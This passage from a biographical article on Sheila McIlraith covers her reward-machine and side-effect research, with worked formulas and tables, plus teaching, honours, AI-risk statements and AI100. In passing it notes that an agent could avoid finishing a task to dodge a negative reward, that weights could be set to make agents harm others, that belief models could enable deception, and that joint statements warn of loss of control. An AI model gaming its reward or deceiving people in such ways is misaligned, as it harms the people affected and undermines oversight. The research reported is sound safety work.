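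If the agent's policy takes the whole stack into account, the number of cases grows rapidly with the length of the path. With four directions, there are more than a million possible paths of ten steps. But to retrace a path, the agent needs only the top item on the stack, which is the latest move stored there. That leaves five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. In the experiments, an agent that used only the top item learned to solve mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells, while one that used the full stack solved only the smallest. The top item may not be enough for other tasks, and Varricchione and colleagues give a procedure for checking whether it is when the length of the task is bounded.

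None of these extensions ensures that the machine rewards the right thing. If the designer forgets to include the decorations, the agent has no reason to avoid breaking them. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this in the journal paper, and McIlraith's later work on side effects addresses it.

### Conferences, honours and students

McIlraith was programme co-chair of the International Semantic Web Conference in 2004, the KR conference in 2012 and AAAI-18, the 2018 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Programme chairs organise the peer review of submissions and decide which papers to accept. She and Kilian Weinberger, her co-chair for AAAI-18, also edited its proceedings. In 2024 she was conference co-chair of ICAPS, a role that covers the whole event.

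She was president of KR Inc. in 2015 and 2016. She was an associate editor of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* from 2004 to 2012 and of JAIR from 2015 to 2025. In 2011 she and Leora Morgenstern edited a special issue of *Artificial Intelligence* in honour of John McCarthy, the originator of the situation calculus.

AAAI made her a fellow in 2011, one of six that year, and the Association for Computing Machinery did the same in 2019. CAIAC gave her its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2024. Its award notice, *Sheila McIlraith*, cites her contributions to knowledge representation, planning and machine learning, and credits "several generations of student advisees" with part of the work on planning and reinforcement learning. In the University of Toronto's announcement, McIlraith also shared the recognition with her students and collaborators.

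Six of her doctoral students have received dissertation awards from ICAPS:

| Student | Award | Research with McIlraith |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Fritz | Honourable mention, 2010 | Checking whether a plan is still the best one while carrying it out |
| Jorge Baier | Honourable mention, 2011 | Planning with temporal goals and preferences |
| Christian Muise | Best dissertation, 2015 | Planning with uncertain outcomes |
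| Alberto Camacho | Best dissertation, 2023 | LTL in planning and reinforcement learning |
| Rodrigo Toro Icarte | Honourable mention, 2023 | Reward machines |
| Maayan Shvo | Honourable mention, 2024 | Recognising the goals and plans of others |

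## Safety research, institute posts and present focus, 2019 to 2026

In September 2019 McIlraith joined the Vector Institute, an independent AI research centre in Toronto, as a faculty member and became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. The chairs programme, run by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, funds researchers to work and train students in Canada under the national AI strategy. She kept her professorship and, from October 2019 to 2021, was also a visiting consulting professor at Samsung's research laboratory in Toronto.

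In March 2020 she became research lead of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, where researchers from computer science, law, philosophy and other fields study how technology affects people. According to her CV, she has been an associate director there since July 2021. In 2025 she joined the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government had set up in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI.

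### Ethics inside computer science courses

In 2020 McIlraith initiated the university's Embedded Ethics Education Initiative, which she leads with several colleagues. The team adds ethics modules to computer science courses. *Sheila McIlraith, Vector Institute* (Vollick, 2023) describes the initiative as the first of its kind in Canada, intended to give future technologists the knowledge, skills and incentives to consider ethics in their designs. Two modules that the team published in 2024 use software from the pandemic. One covers the ethical trade-offs of contact tracing, and the other uses exposure notification to teach students how to justify a decision.

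In October 2023 Vollick expected the programme to reach about 7,000 students the following year. McIlraith now puts annual enrolment in courses with these modules at nearly 10,000. The team has studied the modules' effect on students separately, in conference papers from 2022, 2023 and 2024. The programme won a University of Toronto teaching award in 2024 and a national one in 2025.

### A reward that includes other people

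If a robot takes the shortest route across a room and breaks a vase that nobody told it to avoid, researchers call the damage a negative side effect.

Several earlier methods penalised an agent for reducing its own ability to do things later. *Be Considerate* (2022) instead counted a side effect as negative if it impedes the future wellbeing or agency of others. Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and Toryn Klassen were joint first authors, and McIlraith was the senior member of the group.

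Their illustration is a kitchen that several students share. A robot cooks first, and other people use the kitchen afterwards. The robot cannot control them or rely on their cooperation, so the method treats their behaviour as fixed and changes only the robot's reward. Until the last step, the robot receives its usual reward r₁ multiplied by a weight α₁. On the last step, when its action a takes the kitchen from state s to a final state s′, it receives:

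α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

V is a value function, an estimate of the total reward that somebody else can still expect if the robot leaves the kitchen in state s′. The robot may not know who is coming next or what they want, so the formula adds up several possible value functions, each multiplied by its probability P(V). As before, γ is the discount factor. The weights α₁ and α₂ are "caring coefficients". If α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0, the robot is an ordinary agent that ignores everyone else.

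Suppose every action costs one point and the next person wants to bake cookies. Preheating the oven takes two steps. The robot has no use for the oven but can switch it on before leaving, which costs the robot one point and saves the next person two. With both weights at 1 and no discounting, the robot's total changes by −1 + 2 = +1, so it switches the oven on. If α₂ were below 0.5, it would not.

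Alamdari and colleagues tested this case and three others in simulation, with both weights set to 1. They compared their method with an ordinary reward and with a method based on 2020 work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. In that method, the agent considers future tasks but assumes it will carry them out itself. Each cell gives the extra steps for the robot, then for the next person.

| Case | Ordinary reward | Robot imagines itself returning | *Be Considerate* |
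|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: an open fridge spoils the food | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next person has an allergy | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next person is shorter | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the oven needs preheating | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The two methods differ only when the next person's abilities or needs differ from the robot's. If the robot imagines itself returning and has no allergies, it wipes the kitchen down, which takes one step, but someone with a peanut allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two. In the salt case, a tall robot puts the shaker on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to get it.

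The cookie case also shows that the formula rewards helping as well as avoiding harm. A designer who wants to reward only avoiding harm can replace V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the state of the kitchen when the robot found it. The robot then loses reward for leaving somebody worse off and gains none for leaving them better off. Another version uses only the value function that gives the lowest result, to guard against the worst case.

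These choices led to different behaviour in a test with six agents who all wanted to play with one doll. Using the average, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. Using the worst case, it minimised the distance for whoever was furthest from the doll. Under the harm-only version, it left the doll in its original place, because any move would have made things worse for one of the six.

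McIlraith also studied side effects in automated planning. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines several classes of side effect by how they affect other agents' ability to act, then translates the problem of avoiding them into one that existing cost-minimising planners can solve.

### How much weight to give others

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, includes an experiment showing how the weight α₂ changes behaviour. Two agents worked at the same time in a simulated workshop. Each had to make a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. The second agent followed a fixed routine. The first learned its behaviour from its own reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward at each step.

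| Weight α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From there to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and the second gains 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. If the first agent waits for the second to finish, it loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so waiting is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. In this example, a very small weight therefore prevented nearly all the harm, and raising it above 1 only changed which agent had to wait.

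Larger weights can also lower the total. In the 2022 version of the workshop, where the second agent arrives after the first has left, a high α₂ led the first agent to carry extra materials to the factory for the second. The first agent lost more by doing this than the second gained.

The weights can also differ from person to person. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The owner loses 20 points for each trespass. The first agent walks through the garden if it gives the owner no weight, and walks around it if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the longer path. Keeping the third agent out is worth 200 points to the first agent at a weight of 10 but only 20 at a weight of 1, too few to justify the fence.

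### Who counts, and what do they want?

The method requires someone to decide who counts, how much each person counts and what each of them wants. In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agent the correct value function. In the 2021 version, Alamdari and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tried to work out how to get a realistic set of value functions. They suggested observation, simulation or crowdsourcing as sources, and warned that an agent with wrong estimates might fail to help people or might harm them.

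This is a serious objection, because a designer who no longer has to list every vase still has to supply estimates of what other people value. That may be easier, though, since an estimate that people will want to use the kitchen again covers the fridge, the salt and the oven without separate rules for each.

Comparing rewards between people is harder, because one person's may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, and the formula would favour the second person merely because of the larger scale. The weights could correct for this, but Alamdari and colleagues concede that suitable values may be difficult to determine. They also point out that somebody could set the weights to make an agent deliberately harm others.

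The agent receives the additional reward only when it finishes, so if that reward is negative, the agent may do better by never finishing. The researchers proved that this cannot happen if every step carries a penalty, future rewards are not discounted and the agent has some way of being sure to finish, because the penalties for delaying forever would then add up without limit.

### Side effects on what people believe

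*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) drops the kitchen experiments' assumption that the next person can see everything that matters. An epistemic side effect is a change in what others know or believe that the agent's objective did not explicitly ask for. If a robot moves the dishes to another cupboard while nobody is watching, it does no physical damage but leaves their owner with a false belief about where they are. An agent can also leave people ignorant, for example by changing a password. Even a true belief can do harm, as when an assistant correctly tells somebody during a pandemic that the mall is open, and they get infected there.

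To include such effects, the researchers replaced V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is the history of what the person has observed. The state s′ includes where the dishes are, and h determines where the person will look for them. The same kitchen can therefore have different values for someone who saw the robot move the dishes and someone who did not.

They tested the idea in five small simulated kitchens. In three of them, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, and a person later comes for one or the other. A robot with an ordinary reward puts everything in the nearer cupboard. A person who wants the dishes then loses seven points searching, or never finds them if they check only one cupboard. A robot that wrongly assumes the person can see inside the cupboards puts everything where it would be quickest to reach, and a person looking for the utensils loses one point.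 With the new method, the robot gives up four extra points to put each item back where the person expects it, and the person loses nothing.

In the fourth kitchen, the floor is wet, and the robot would knock over the warning sign if it took the shortest path. Under both comparison methods it takes that path, and the person slips and loses ten points. Under the new method the robot goes around the sign, and the detour loses two points. In the fifth kitchen, the person would see expired food in an open cupboard and eat it. Only the new method has the robot close the cupboard door.

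These results show that the idea works when the researchers write the person's behaviour by hand. Klassen and colleagues presented the paper in a conference track for early ideas and listed what was missing. The method has no explicit model of beliefs, so it can penalise a false belief, including one caused by deception, only if that belief lowers the person's reward. Penalising all false beliefs would not be right either, since many people think it acceptable to tell children about the tooth fairy. People also forget things and fail to draw obvious conclusions, which standard logics of belief do not allow for.

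A workshop version of the paper won an AI Risk Analysis Award in 2022. Its title, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, ends with the same qualifier as the title of McIlraith's 1997 paper on ramifications.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), by another research group, cites both versions and combines consideration for others with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others. McIlraith's own group has since worked on fairness over a series of decisions and on alignment with people who hold different values. In 2025 she and her colleagues presented workshop papers on monitoring whether advanced AI systems comply with rules and on "unlearning", which removes the influence of selected training data from a language model. That year she also co-wrote, with many others,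 a study of how language-model agents behave when their interests partly conflict. This later work includes much larger systems than the kitchen robots, but it does not test the considerate reward outside small simulations.

### Joint statements on AI risk

McIlraith took part in discussions of AI's long-term risks well before she published on safety. In 2008 and 2009 she served on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-term AI Futures, which Eric Horvitz convened as the association's president. The chairs' interim report of August 2009 described general scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and about people losing control of AI on a large scale, but it recommended more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems.

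Fifteen years later she was one of 25 authors of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024. The others included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daniel Kahneman. They treated large-scale loss of control as a serious possibility and made several demands:

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
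- Governments should set up well-funded expert bodies that can act quickly, and should require developers to show that their systems are safe.
- Stricter rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches specified levels of capability.
- For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, limit what the systems may do by themselves and halt work if necessary.

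Both documents present group views, so the difference between them is not good evidence of how McIlraith's own opinion changed. Her individual talks from these years include "Doing the Right Thing: and getting your AI to do the same" (2019) and "Artificial Intelligence: Promise and Peril for Humanity" (2020).

### The One Hundred Year Study

The 2008 to 2009 panel also led to AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Horvitz concluded that the panel's questions were too large for a single study and proposed a programme lasting a century, which Stanford University accepted in 2014. McIlraith has been on the AI100 standing committee since 2018. She became chair-elect in 2023 and chair in 2025.

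The committee frames the questions for each report and recruits a new study panel every five years to answer them and write the report. According to Stanford HAI's *Mike Wooldridge*, the committee commissioned the 2026 edition, and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford led the panel. The report's conclusions are therefore those of Wooldridge and the other panel members, not McIlraith.

That report, *AI Goes Mainstream: The Scaling Era and the Rise of Generative AI*, appeared on 10 November 2026. The panel answered 12 standing questions and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). It concluded that larger models and more data had produced the main advances of those five years, but that this approach was running into limits. It also found that the public had little say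 in how companies develop and use AI, and that governments agreed on little about how to regulate it.

The panel judged that AI "is not yet paying its way", despite record investment in chips and data centres (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). It also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

### "Purposeful" theory of mind

In 2025 McIlraith became one of seven new senior fellows of AI2050, a research programme of the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Her project is about what she calls purposeful theory of mind. As Schmidt Sciences describes it, an AI system should have theory of mind in the usual sense and also consider how its actions will affect people's welfare and agency. It should also have an incentive to take that welfare and agency into account when pursuing its own objectives.

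The second part is close to the aim of *Be Considerate*. The first would supply an explicit model of what people believe, which the work on epistemic side effects lacked. With Muise and others, McIlraith had already developed planners that model nested beliefs, such as what Ann thinks Bob believes. With her student Maayan Shvo, she had also used theory of mind to correct people's misconceptions about plans and to help robots offer assistance before anyone asks.

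A system could use a model of people's beliefs to deceive them as well as to be considerate, so the project also depends on the system's incentive and on the decision about whose welfare that incentive includes.
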